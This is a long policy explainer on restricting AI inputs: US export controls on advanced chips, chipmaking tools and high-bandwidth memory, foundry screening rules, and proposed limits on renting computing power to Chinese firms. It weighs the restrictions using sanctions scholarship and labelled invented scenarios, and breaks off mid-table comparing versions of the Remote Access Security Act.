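# Which restrictions on AI inputs have real leverage: chips, chipmaking tools, rented computing power and investment

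## What the restrictions are, and how to tell leverage from signalling

Restrictions on AI inputs withhold advanced chips, chipmaking machines, rented computing power or money from AI developers. Governments impose most of them, usually by requiring companies to get a licence before selling a product abroad. Suppliers can also choose to turn a customer away, and investors can sell a company's shares. Some people who propose restrictions hope to keep a military rival behind, while others hope to slow the whole field or make one particular company behave more carefully.

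The largest programme of this kind is the United States' control of chip exports to China, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Reuters' November 2026 explainer, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, traces it from October 2022, when Washington imposed its first sweeping limits. A year later the government tightened them, partly because companies such as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below the thresholds. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the extension, but did not formally replace it until November 2026. Meanwhile, it had begun to license sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the most powerful, to Chinese buyers.

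A restriction has leverage if it harms the target in a way the target cannot easily avoid, and if those imposing it will keep accepting the harm to themselves. A restriction without leverage may still signal disapproval, which is sometimes all that those imposing it intend.

### The chain of inputs

The production chain behind a large AI model starts with chipmaking tools, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon and then etch, coat and inspect the result. A handful of companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make most of these tools. Foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, buy them and manufacture chips to other companies' designs. According to *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, US rules require foundries to screen incoming design files for high-bandwidth memory and for more than 50 billion transistors, since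 either may mean that a customer is disguising an order for a controlled AI chip.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside the processor. AI chips need it because ordinary memory cannot deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and only a few firms make the most advanced versions. The processor and memory together form the finished chip that Nvidia, AMD or Huawei sells. Data-centre operators install thousands of these chips, with the power and cooling they require. Some developers own the data centre they use, but many rent and can use the chips over a network (remote access), so the developer and the chips may be in different countries. Every stage also needs money, which the foundry spends on its plant, the operator on chips, and the developer on rent and salaries.

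How soon a restriction takes effect depends on where in the supply chain it falls. A foundry that cannot buy new tools keeps producing with its old ones, so developers may not feel the shortage for years. A ban on chip sales stops the stock of chips from growing but leaves installed chips running. Ending a rental contract takes away computing power already in use.

Four kinds of restriction apply to this chain. An export control lets a government withhold goods, software or technology by requiring a licence to sell them abroad. Only a state can impose one, and several states must join in if the target could buy the same thing elsewhere. The United States extends its controls through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology, and through end-use controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with an item.

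Hardware supply controls are restrictions that suppliers impose themselves. A company that makes chips or tools refuses an order, rations its output, or builds in a feature that limits where the product will work. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in June 2025. The US government, which had been investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, put the company on a trade blacklist about seventeen months later.

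Cloud limits withhold rented computing power. A cloud company can apply them after know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns it, and a state can order the company to do so. The US rule of November 2026 limits access indirectly by restricting the sale of chips to data centres outside the United States that supply a high volume of computing power to firms headquartered in China. *Beyond Chips*, from the Washington policy institute American Action Forum, describes a more direct measure, the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives has passed the act, which would extend export-control authority to cloud access itself.

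Disinvestment withholds money. Investors sell a company's shares or debt, or decline to buy more, and a state can forbid its citizens to invest.

### How to count computing power

Counting chips is of little use to a regulator when one chip may do ten times the work of another, so BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). According to Compute Law Blog, TPP is 2 times the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiply-accumulate consists of one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips tend to run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels that gain.

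Nvidia rates its H100, a 2022 chip that became a common yardstick, at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. BIS (2026) considers licences for China and Macau case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100's TPP is about three quarters of that limit. Rules can also use TPP to cap quantities. Under a February 2025 text of BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, one recipient could take up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

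H100-equivalents measure computing power as the number of H100s that would supply it. A cluster with a total TPP of 158 million has 10,000 H100-equivalents, whatever chips it contains. Some estimates use B300-equivalents, based on a later and much more powerful Nvidia chip, so comparing the two kinds of figure requires converting one of them.

Both units leave out memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), notes that the H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent. But its larger and newer memory makes it better at inference (running a finished model). The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP well under a fifth of the H100's, yet IFP's *The H20 Problem* puts it 20% ahead of the H100 at inference. An estimate in H100-equivalents therefore indicates fairly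 well how large a model someone could train, but less well how many users they could serve.

### Constraint, coercion and signalling

Scholars of economic sanctions have long argued over why states keep imposing them if they do not work, a question that James Lindsay put in 1986 and that Nossal (1989) takes up in *International Sanctions as International Punishment*. One answer is that states want several things from a sanction, and changing the target's behaviour is only one of them. Nossal reports that the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who studied the measures against Rhodesia after its white-minority government declared independence from Britain, gave sanctions an "expressive function", which is to show everyone that the sender disapproves. Francesco Giumelli's *New Analytical Categories for Assessing EU Sanctions* later sorted the aims into three categories and tried the scheme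 on European measures against Belarus, Zimbabwe and Uzbekistan.

Coercion is an attempt to make the target change course. Constraint reduces what the target can do, whatever it wants. Signalling expresses a position to the target or to onlookers. One measure can serve more than one of these purposes. *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, gives the example of an asset freeze, which may press an individual to stop financing terrorism and also leave a group without the means to commit it.

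The aims call for different conduct, which helps to tell them apart. Coercion needs a demand that the target can meet, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that it works better while the sanction is only a threat than after the sender imposes it. Warning the target is a mistake when the aim is constraint. Tyler Kustra points out that stating a demand and waiting only gives the target more time to carry on, and a target that expects a sanction can stockpile and look for other suppliers.

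By this test, the US chip rules are mainly a constraint. BIS says its objective is to maintain American technological superiority, and it sets its thresholds by what a chip can do. The rules contain no safety standard that a Chinese developer could adopt to become exempt.

Sanctions meant to constrain a target have worked more often than those meant to coerce it, though their successes are harder to see. In research on United Nations sanctions that Biersteker and van Bergeijk report, measures meant to constrain or to signal were effective 27% of the time, and measures meant to coerce 10%. IAI, an institute of international affairs in Rome, illustrates the difficulty with Russia's war in Ukraine. Sanctions have clearly not made Vladimir Putin stop, but showing that they have made his army fight less well requires estimating how it would have fought without them.

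This literature fits chip controls imperfectly. Nossal uses "sanction" only for the punishment of a wrong, whereas BIS restricts chips because of what a rival could do with them. IAI defines the term more broadly and counts export licensing among the most common forms of sanction. The three aims apply to chip controls under either definition, but the success rates may not, because they come from UN measures against governments, armed groups and individuals, most of whom had no semiconductor industry to build up in response.

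### When a signal is worth sending

A signal can change what others do if sending it requires a sacrifice. Anyone can issue a statement of concern, so it doesn't show what its author would sacrifice. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a leader can make a signal credible. He can tie his hands with a public commitment that voters will punish him for abandoning, or he can sink costs in advance, as when he mobilises troops. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested these and two further mechanisms in experiments and found that all four could raise credibility when the costs were high. Signalling still has a poor reputation. Cato Institute's *Economic Sanctions* concludes that sanctions serve chiefly to send signals, and that the pressure to impose them will outlast their meagre results while American industry loses competitiveness.

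Some restrictions require little sacrifice from those who impose them. Galtung (1967), *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions*, reports in its footnotes that the less a country traded with Rhodesia, the more complete its boycott was. Galtung based this on a UN press release and warned readers to treat it with the utmost caution. An investment fund that sells a tiny holding in an AI company also gives up little, whereas a chipmaker that gave up one of its largest customers would show something about its priorities.

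A restriction is a believable signal when it is expensive for the country imposing it. But that expense also gives the country a reason to lift the restriction, which works as a constraint only while it lasts.

### Four questions for every measure

In *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, Baldwin distinguishes whether a sanction works from whether to use it. He argues that a policymaker needs to know how effective it will be, for which goal and against which target, at what cost, and compared with what alternatives. For AI inputs, most of this depends on four things: how much of the input the measure withholds, how soon the target can replace it, whether the imposer can detect evasion, and who bears the cost.

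How much a restriction withholds depends on the imposing countries' share of supply and on how many other suppliers decline to join. Galtung's notes estimate that in early 1966 export sanctions against Rhodesia were 70% effective in West Germany, 45% in the United States, and 0% in South Africa, Malawi and the Portuguese territories. Schneider, who reassessed Galtung's article in 2026, finds support in recent research for Galtung's view that multilateral organisations get more from sanctions than single states do. Allies can also differ in how strictly they control AI inputs. The American Action Forum observes that US controls have historically been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, so foreign companies could take the business American suppliers gave up.

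A restriction that looks strong at first can fail if its target finds substitutes. When Rhodesia faced an oil embargo, oil met only 27% of its energy needs, coal and hydroelectric power covered the rest, and the railways went back from diesel engines to steam. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that, across many cases, about 40% of successes in changing behaviour came in the first year, while some 60% of failures ran for more than three years. Part of that pattern must arise because governments lift sanctions once they work, but targets do adjust. An AI developer can use domestic chips, rent computing power, or find methods that need less of it. The American Action Forum cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built highly capable models despite limited access to computing power.

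Undetected evasion weakens a restriction and makes its effect harder to measure. In March 2026, according to Reuters, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. The case suggests that smuggling can be large, but the total is unknown because the authorities know only about what they have caught. Nvidia has built software that could indicate which country a chip is running in, which would help, but the feature is optional and Nvidia opposes a bill to make location checks compulsory.

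Restrictions impose costs on the target, the imposing state, its companies and bystanders. The official who bans a sale seldom bears those costs, but the chip company does, so it has good reason to lobby for a change in the rule. Baldwin's definition of success includes these costs, so a sanction that secures compliance only by bankrupting the state that imposed it does not count as a success.

### An invented case

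The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 40,000 H100-equivalents and plans to buy 60,000 more over the coming year, for a total of 100,000. Then a group of states bans chip sales to the developer. Companies in those states make 90% of the chips it could buy.

| Invented case, at the end of the year | H100-equivalents | Short of plan |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 100,000 | 0% |
| Ban, with no replacement or evasion | 46,000 | 54% |
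| Developer adds domestic chips and rents abroad | 73,000 | 27% |
| Smugglers deliver chips as well | 82,000 | 18% |
| Same, but the states also stop the renting | 67,000 | 33% |

The ban withholds 54,000 of the 60,000 chips. The developer replaces half of those, buying 12,000 from a domestic chipmaker and renting 15,000 in a third country. Smugglers bring in another 9,000, but the imposing states detect only 3,000 of them, so their officials believe the developer is 24% short of its plan when it is 18% short. It has added 42,000 chips in the year instead of 60,000, and at that pace it will reach its target about five months late.

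At $25,000 a chip, the suppliers have lost $1.35 billion in sales. If other customers buy nine tenths of those chips, the loss shrinks to $135 million and the suppliers may tolerate it for years. If nobody else buys them, the pressure to end the ban begins at once.

If the states then stop the renting too, the developer finishes the year with 67,000 chips and reaches its target nearly fifteen months late. The rented chips were less than a fifth of its computing power, but losing them almost triples the delay because the developer is further from its target and approaching it more slowly.

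Suppose instead that the only measure is a pension fund's sale of its 2% stake in the developer to another investor. The developer loses no cash, since the money passes between the two investors, and it gets its chips on time unless a lower share price makes its next round of fundraising more expensive. The fund has sent a signal, and how seriously others take it will depend on what the fund gave up.

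The developer does not become more careful in any of these versions. Most of the real evidence concerns measures meant to hold back one target, China, and slowing a rival does not show that restrictions can change a developer's conduct. A developer short of chips decides for itself what to cut, and it may cut safety research, which also uses computing power. To change conduct, whoever imposes a restriction would need to attach a demand to it. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that targets comply more readily with a narrow demand, such as handing over suspects, than with a general call to improve. A requirement to let outside testers examine a model before release would be narrow in this sense, unlike a requirement to develop AI responsibly.

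## The case for controlling chips and the tools that make them

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing hardware. Hardware is the hardest of these to copy and the easiest to withhold, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who downloads a dataset or a research paper can easily pass it on, and taking the original off the web does not retrieve the copies. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Nobody can copy a chip this way, and the capacity one developer is using is unavailable to others.

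Sastry and colleagues give four reasons governments can control hardware. It is detectable, because large clusters use a lot of electricity. They cite a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud division announced. Each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers alone need more than 25 megawatts, and a building with that much power needs permits and usually shows up in satellite images. Hardware is excludable, because a developer has to own chips or rent them, and whoever holds them can disconnect a user. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up what each one can do, whereas nobody has a good measure of a company's research talent. The fourth reason is that only a few companies make it. Sastry and colleagues rate computing power high on all four properties and no other input high on any of them, though the ratings are their judgement. They concede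 that an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that an outsider who finds one still cannot tell which models it runs.

A government might want to act before a model exists because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in one place, while running a copy may take only a few dozen. If someone stole the finished model or its owner published it, the government would have to find and stop many small users instead of a few large ones.

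Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to use computing power to see who is building what, steer resources towards beneficial projects and enforce safety rules. They were not arguing for denying chips to China, and they warned that restrictions give the excluded country more reason to build its own supply. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the case for the American controls. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he argues that China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. That would leave advanced chips as the one important input that the United States and its allies can still withhold. He may overrate China on some of the five, but his argument requires only that China could make up a shortage of any of them sooner than a shortage of chips.

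### Where the supply chain narrows

Having few suppliers gives leverage only if the buyer cannot soon make the product itself, and how long that would take varies widely along the supply chain. The market shares that Sastry and colleagues collected date from 2020 to 2023, so they do not show recent shifts. But supply still looked highly concentrated in 2025, when Huawei's AI chips added only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's, by McGuire's most generous estimate.

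ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Refusing to sell them takes effect slowly because a foundry still has its older machines, which some analysts think could also make advanced chips, though much less efficiently. The refusal affects the quality and price of the next generation of chips.

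Something like this seems to have happened in China, where the United States has restricted access to chipmaking tools since the first Trump administration. In December 2025 McGuire described SMIC, China's leading foundry, as stuck at 7 nanometres. The figure labels a generation of chipmaking, and smaller numbers are more advanced. Nvidia last used that generation for its A100, released in 2020. According to a 2026 essay from the Asia Society's centre on China, SMIC has a 5-nanometre-class process, but it costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and produces about a third as many usable chips from each batch. On either account, SMIC cannot make advanced chips at a competitive price. Some of the gap with TSMC would exist anyway, since SMIC was already behind before the restrictions began.

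McGuire compared Huawei's published plans with Nvidia's and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap would grow to seventeen times by the second half of 2027. The chips Huawei planned for 2026 were less powerful than its existing 910C. McGuire suspects that SMIC was struggling to make high-performing chips in quantity. He writes that Huawei "is evidence that the controls are working" and is no reason to relax them.

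Losing a foundry cuts a firm's chip supply much sooner than losing access to new tools. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. A designer that loses its foundry runs short of chips within months, once it has sold those already in production, and must rework its design for another factory. US rules forbid foreign foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese firms, so those firms must rely on factories in China.

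The controls have not been fully enforced. According to McGuire, TSMC breached them in 2023 and 2024 by making nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. After the supply stopped, Huawei could still have these dies packaged with memory into finished chips. McGuire thinks that most or even all of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips may contain TSMC dies. If so, Huawei's recent sales reflect a failure of enforcement more than SMIC's ability to make chips.

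High-bandwidth memory comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the early chip rules concentrated on processors, and that BIS began to control memory only in December 2024. A shortage followed within about a year. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of memory. Even if every chip used two dies, as the 910C does, more than half of the dies would go unused.

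Controls on memory take effect faster than controls on chipmaking tools because every finished chip uses up memory, so a stockpile only delays the shortage. Memory controls also limit what a developer can do with the processors it gets. The H20, for example, outperforms the H100 at inference because it has faster memory.

Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, which most AI developers use. Yet chip design is probably the easiest of these businesses for a newcomer to enter, since it needs engineers and software but no factory. Huawei already designs its own chips, and researchers at DeepSeek found that its 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. But Huawei lacks the means to manufacture its designs in volume. A ban on Nvidia's sales therefore hurts China mainly because the other controls are in place. Without the ban, those controls would matter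 less, because Chinese developers could buy from Nvidia what Huawei cannot make.

### What a sales ban does to installed chips

A ban on chip sales works slowly because installed chips keep running. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of computing power. A ban then cuts the first off from new chips, while the second triples its stock every year. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Years after the ban (illustrative) | Banned country's stock | Rival's stock | Banned country's stock as a share of rival's | The share if its own factories add 50% a year |
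|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 900 | 11% | 25% |

If the banned country and its rival start with equal stocks, and the banned country's stock multiplies by *g* each year while its rival's triples, its stock after *t* years is (*g*/3)^*t* of its rival's. With a frozen stock, *g* is 1 and that share falls to about 11% after two years. Domestic factories that add 50% a year raise *g* to 1.5 and the two-year share to 25%, but the country would have to triple its stock each year to keep up.

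Actual growth has been at least this fast by one measure. McGuire reports that the computing power behind a leading training run has grown by an average factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer that could just manage such a run when the ban began, by using all its chips for three months, would need more than twelve months on the same chips to match the leaders a year later. After two years it would need nearly four and a half years, and the leaders would have moved to larger runs long before it finished.

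If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, then after two years the frozen stock of 100 units can do what once took 400. The rival has the same methods and nine times the hardware, so the ratio is still 11%. A chip ban can therefore help a government stay ahead, but it does much less to keep a particular dangerous capability out of everyone's reach, because the banned country may reach it later with the chips it has. Sastry and colleagues list better algorithms, and small specialised models with dangerous capabilities, among the limits of controlling computing power.

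Developers can also run short of chips when serving customers, which takes computing power every day. The Asia Society essay describes supplying a model to users around the world as a very different task from building one, and concedes that Chinese developers have built competitive models with a fraction of their American rivals' computing power. But after Zhipu AI, one of those developers, released its GLM 4.7 model, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their earlier daily level. DeepSeek's service also degrades often. These problems are weak evidence for the effect of the controls, since McGuire says that Nvidia can barely keep up with demand in the United States as well. They do show that Chinese developers would use more chips if they could get them.

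### How American rules reach foreign companies

ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and two of the three big memory makers are South Korean, so a control on goods leaving the United States would miss most of what they sell. The foreign direct product rule brings their products under American law. It covers an item made abroad, even one with no American content, if the item is the direct product of American software or technology, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a direct product. The law defines a direct product as the "immediate product" made by using the technology or software, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*.

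Suppose a Chinese company sends TSMC a design for an AI chip. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, partly with machines that use American technology, so the chip is a direct product of that technology. If it is powerful enough, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it, even though the buyer, the seller and the chip have never been in the United States. The Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the October 2023 version applies anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

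In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools. A tool can fall under American control if it contains a single chip of US origin, and BIS tells exporters to presume that every tool does. Mondaq's article on memory concludes that this affects virtually every chipmaking tool in the world. But BIS restricted only a specified set of tools for the whole of China. It restricted almost all the others only for sixteen named organisations that it linked to advanced chipmaking.

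A foreign company that ignores these rules risks being put on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, which can cut it off from American parts and software. That is a serious threat to a toolmaker or foundry that depends on them. The rules still allow substantial trade with China. ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

### From the first limits to the H200

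The October 2022 rules restricted sales to China of chips at least as capable as the A100, and of the tools and software for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security has continued to work on both, and describes its aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them. Both restrictions are needed because a ban on chips alone would give Chinese manufacturers a captive market and let them buy the machines to supply it, while a ban on tools alone would let developers keep importing chips.

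The first rules covered a chip only if it had both high processing performance and fast connections to other chips, so a powerful chip with slower connections could escape them. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is roughly processing power for a given area of silicon, to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips. BIS also required licences for many more countries through which chips might reach China. It added tools to the controlled list as well, apparently to match restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had adopted, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The controls on memory and foreign tools followed in December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says that these were meant to delay China's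 development of advanced AI and impair its effort to build its own chip industry.

The worldwide licence requirement of January 2025, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was far more ambitious. It would have sorted countries into tiers, each with its own licensing terms for advanced chips, and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. For the next eighteen months, companies were unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

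Meanwhile, the United States had relaxed its limits on what China could buy. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse a licence to sell a chip as powerful as the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The seller has to certify that the exports will not delay any American order or use foundry capacity that American customers need. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen its customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.

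Shipments of a product to China and Macau are also capped at 50% of what the seller has shipped of that product to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China. Because each product has its own cap, which rises with U.S. shipments, the rule sets no fixed limit on China's computing power.

McGuire objected to the H200 decision before BIS had written the rule. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell in China. It also contains a type of high-bandwidth memory that US rules forbid companies to sell to China separately. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until at least 2028. Sales may never come close to that number, as Nvidia has since said it has stopped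 selling H200s under licence. But the episode shows that a supplier's dominance gives its government leverage only while the government is willing to refuse the sale.

American officials have called their approach a "small yard, high fence", meaning that they control few technologies but do so strictly. Some analysts say that the yard has grown too large and that Washington should cut the list of controlled products. Paul Triolo, who is also at the Asia Society, has proposed lifting the controls on memory altogether. The centre's essay argues against this view. It says that the controls did not create China's ambition to be self-sufficient in chips, which dates from 2014, and that the real fault is "not that the yard is too large but that the fence is too short." It also says that a smuggler can defeat the present system by relabelling shipments in a rented warehouse.

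### Foundries, packagers and chip designers

The three million Huawei dies show another way around the controls. A foundry sees a design file and a customer's name, and the customer can conceal what a chip is for and who will end up with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to deal with this in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out how foundries and packaging companies should check their orders. They must now presume that a processor made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with enough transistors, is a controlled data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise.

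The November 2026 rule, best known for limiting overseas data centres, also makes this presumption harder to overcome. Before, a foundry or an approved packager could sometimes overcome it by attesting to features of the finished chip, such as a low transistor count. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS has closed two such routes for designers whose location or ultimate parent is in China, in other countries that US export rules treat as higher risk, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. For their chips, the designer itself generally has to be "approved" or "authorized".

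BIS grants designers approved status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, most of them American allies. Israel is in neither group, so an Israeli designer of advanced chips that does not already have approved status faces immediate disruption. If a chip counts as a controlled data-centre chip and its designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry or packager needs a licence to ship it to any country. Earlier controls depended mainly on where a chip was going and who would use it, whereas this one depends on who designed it.

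Foundries seem to have reacted within days. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and by 22 November Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* had relayed a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC was holding back several shipments for checks, including some for non-Chinese customers. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the rule affected processors for phones and self-driving cars as well as data centres, since many ordinary products use chips of these generations. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed the pause and that nobody had said how many shipments it involved or how long it would last. If the report is right, it supports the view that a foundry can cut customers off very quickly. It also suggests the foundry cannot easily tell a disguised AI chip from a phone processor, so the rule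 will also disrupt companies that have nothing to do with AI.

### What the MATCH Act would add

The foundry rule does nothing about chips that SMIC makes in China with machines it already owns. The MATCH Act, which congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to attach to the annual defence bill, targets those machines. The act would further restrict the tools that foreign companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China, the reporter Maggie Eastland writes. After a period of negotiation between American officials and allied governments, the administration would have to impose the controls on foreign companies itself, using extraterritorial powers that BIS has so far used selectively.

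The provisions on servicing could matter more in the short run than a ban on new tools, which leaves existing ones in place. Lithography machines are delicate and need spare parts and regular maintenance by engineers who know them. If ASML stopped servicing the scanners it has already sold, Chinese foundries might lose output within months, rather than failing to improve over years. How much they would lose depends on how well their own engineers could keep the machines running.

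An earlier version of the bill would have banned such servicing. Eastland reports that Congress has softened the bill, which would now require companies to get American permission to service restricted tools. If BIS refused most applications, the effect would be close to the original ban, and if it approved most of them, little would change for Chinese factories beyond the paperwork. Unlike a ban, licensing would also let Washington offer continued servicing in return for concessions.

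## The case for controlling rented computing power

None of these controls stops a Chinese developer from using chips somebody else owns. The Wall Street Journal traced one such arrangement, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* and PC Gamer retell. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. Aivres then sold 32 racks of servers containing about 2,300 of the chips to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for around $100 million. Indosat had already lined up INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, as a customer. President Trump had said Nvidia would not sell Blackwell chips to China.

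Tom's Hardware reports that the chips are with an operator in Jakarta, while PC Gamer reports that they ended up in China. The Jakarta account fits better with Tom's Hardware's description of the arrangement as legal. From Shanghai, INF Tech could send its data and programs to Jakarta over the network and receive the results. The sales ban seemed not to apply, since no chip went to China and no Chinese company bought one. But a blacklisted company did have an interest in the deal. Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent, and Washington put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on Chinese military supercomputers.

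Many others seem to have done the same. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its limits on China. Smugglers probably moved some of those chips on to China, but renting them to Chinese companies looked lawful and was easier. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, cites reports that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s in 2026, which would add about 60% to the advanced computing power available to China.

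### Why access is easier to control than a chip

A ban on chip sales does not affect chips already installed, but a cloud operator can close a customer's account within hours and rent the chips to somebody else.

The operator can also choose which customers to restrict and by how much. It could let a Chinese hospital group keep renting 200 chips while refusing 20,000 to a company training a large model. A licence to sell chips can carry similar conditions, but the seller can do little to enforce them once the chips are in Shanghai. Operators that charge by use already record how much computing power each customer uses, though not necessarily what for.

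A government can restore access to rented computing power as easily as it can withdraw it. This is useful for changing a developer's conduct, because the government could let the renting resume once the developer met a demand. Once it has allowed a company to sell chips, by contrast, it can only offer to permit more sales.

This power has limits. Cutting off a customer does not recover a model that the customer has trained and downloaded. Only the operator can disconnect a customer, so Washington needs the operator to obey. Its main hold over a company like Indosat is the threat to refuse it more chips. Indosat would also bear much of the cost of a cutoff, because it spent around $100 million on servers with a particular customer in mind. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing problems could reduce a data centre's revenue and the value of its collateral, making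 its debts harder to repay. Operators will look hard for a way around the rule unless they can quickly find another tenant.

### Why American law did not clearly cover renting

Export controls apply to things that someone sends or transfers, and a rented chip stays where it is. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user," as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

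In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. As National Law Review points out, the rule was unclear about whether chips that a Malaysian company bought and then rented to a Chinese one were "for" the Chinese company. Companies treated such rentals as permitted.

In November 2026 BIS told them they had been wrong. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered arrangements in which a Chinese company directly or indirectly bought the chips, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. If INF Tech was using most of the Jakarta data centre's computing power, its arrangement may have needed a licence all along.

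Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of the earlier law contestable. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which counts against that account. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law before it could regulate the rental of computing power.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from which BIS draws its powers, to make clear that those powers extend to remote access. BIS would still have to write rules on which customers need a licence and for how much computing power, so the act would not itself end any rental contract. The House of Representatives passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. If the bill does not become law before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

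The House and Senate texts differ over which services they cover. Both draw on standard categories of cloud service:

| Service | What the customer does | Senate text | IAPS's proposal | House text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Rents machines and installs its own software | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Platform | Brings data and code, and trains on a system the provider manages | Not covered | Covered | Apparently covered |
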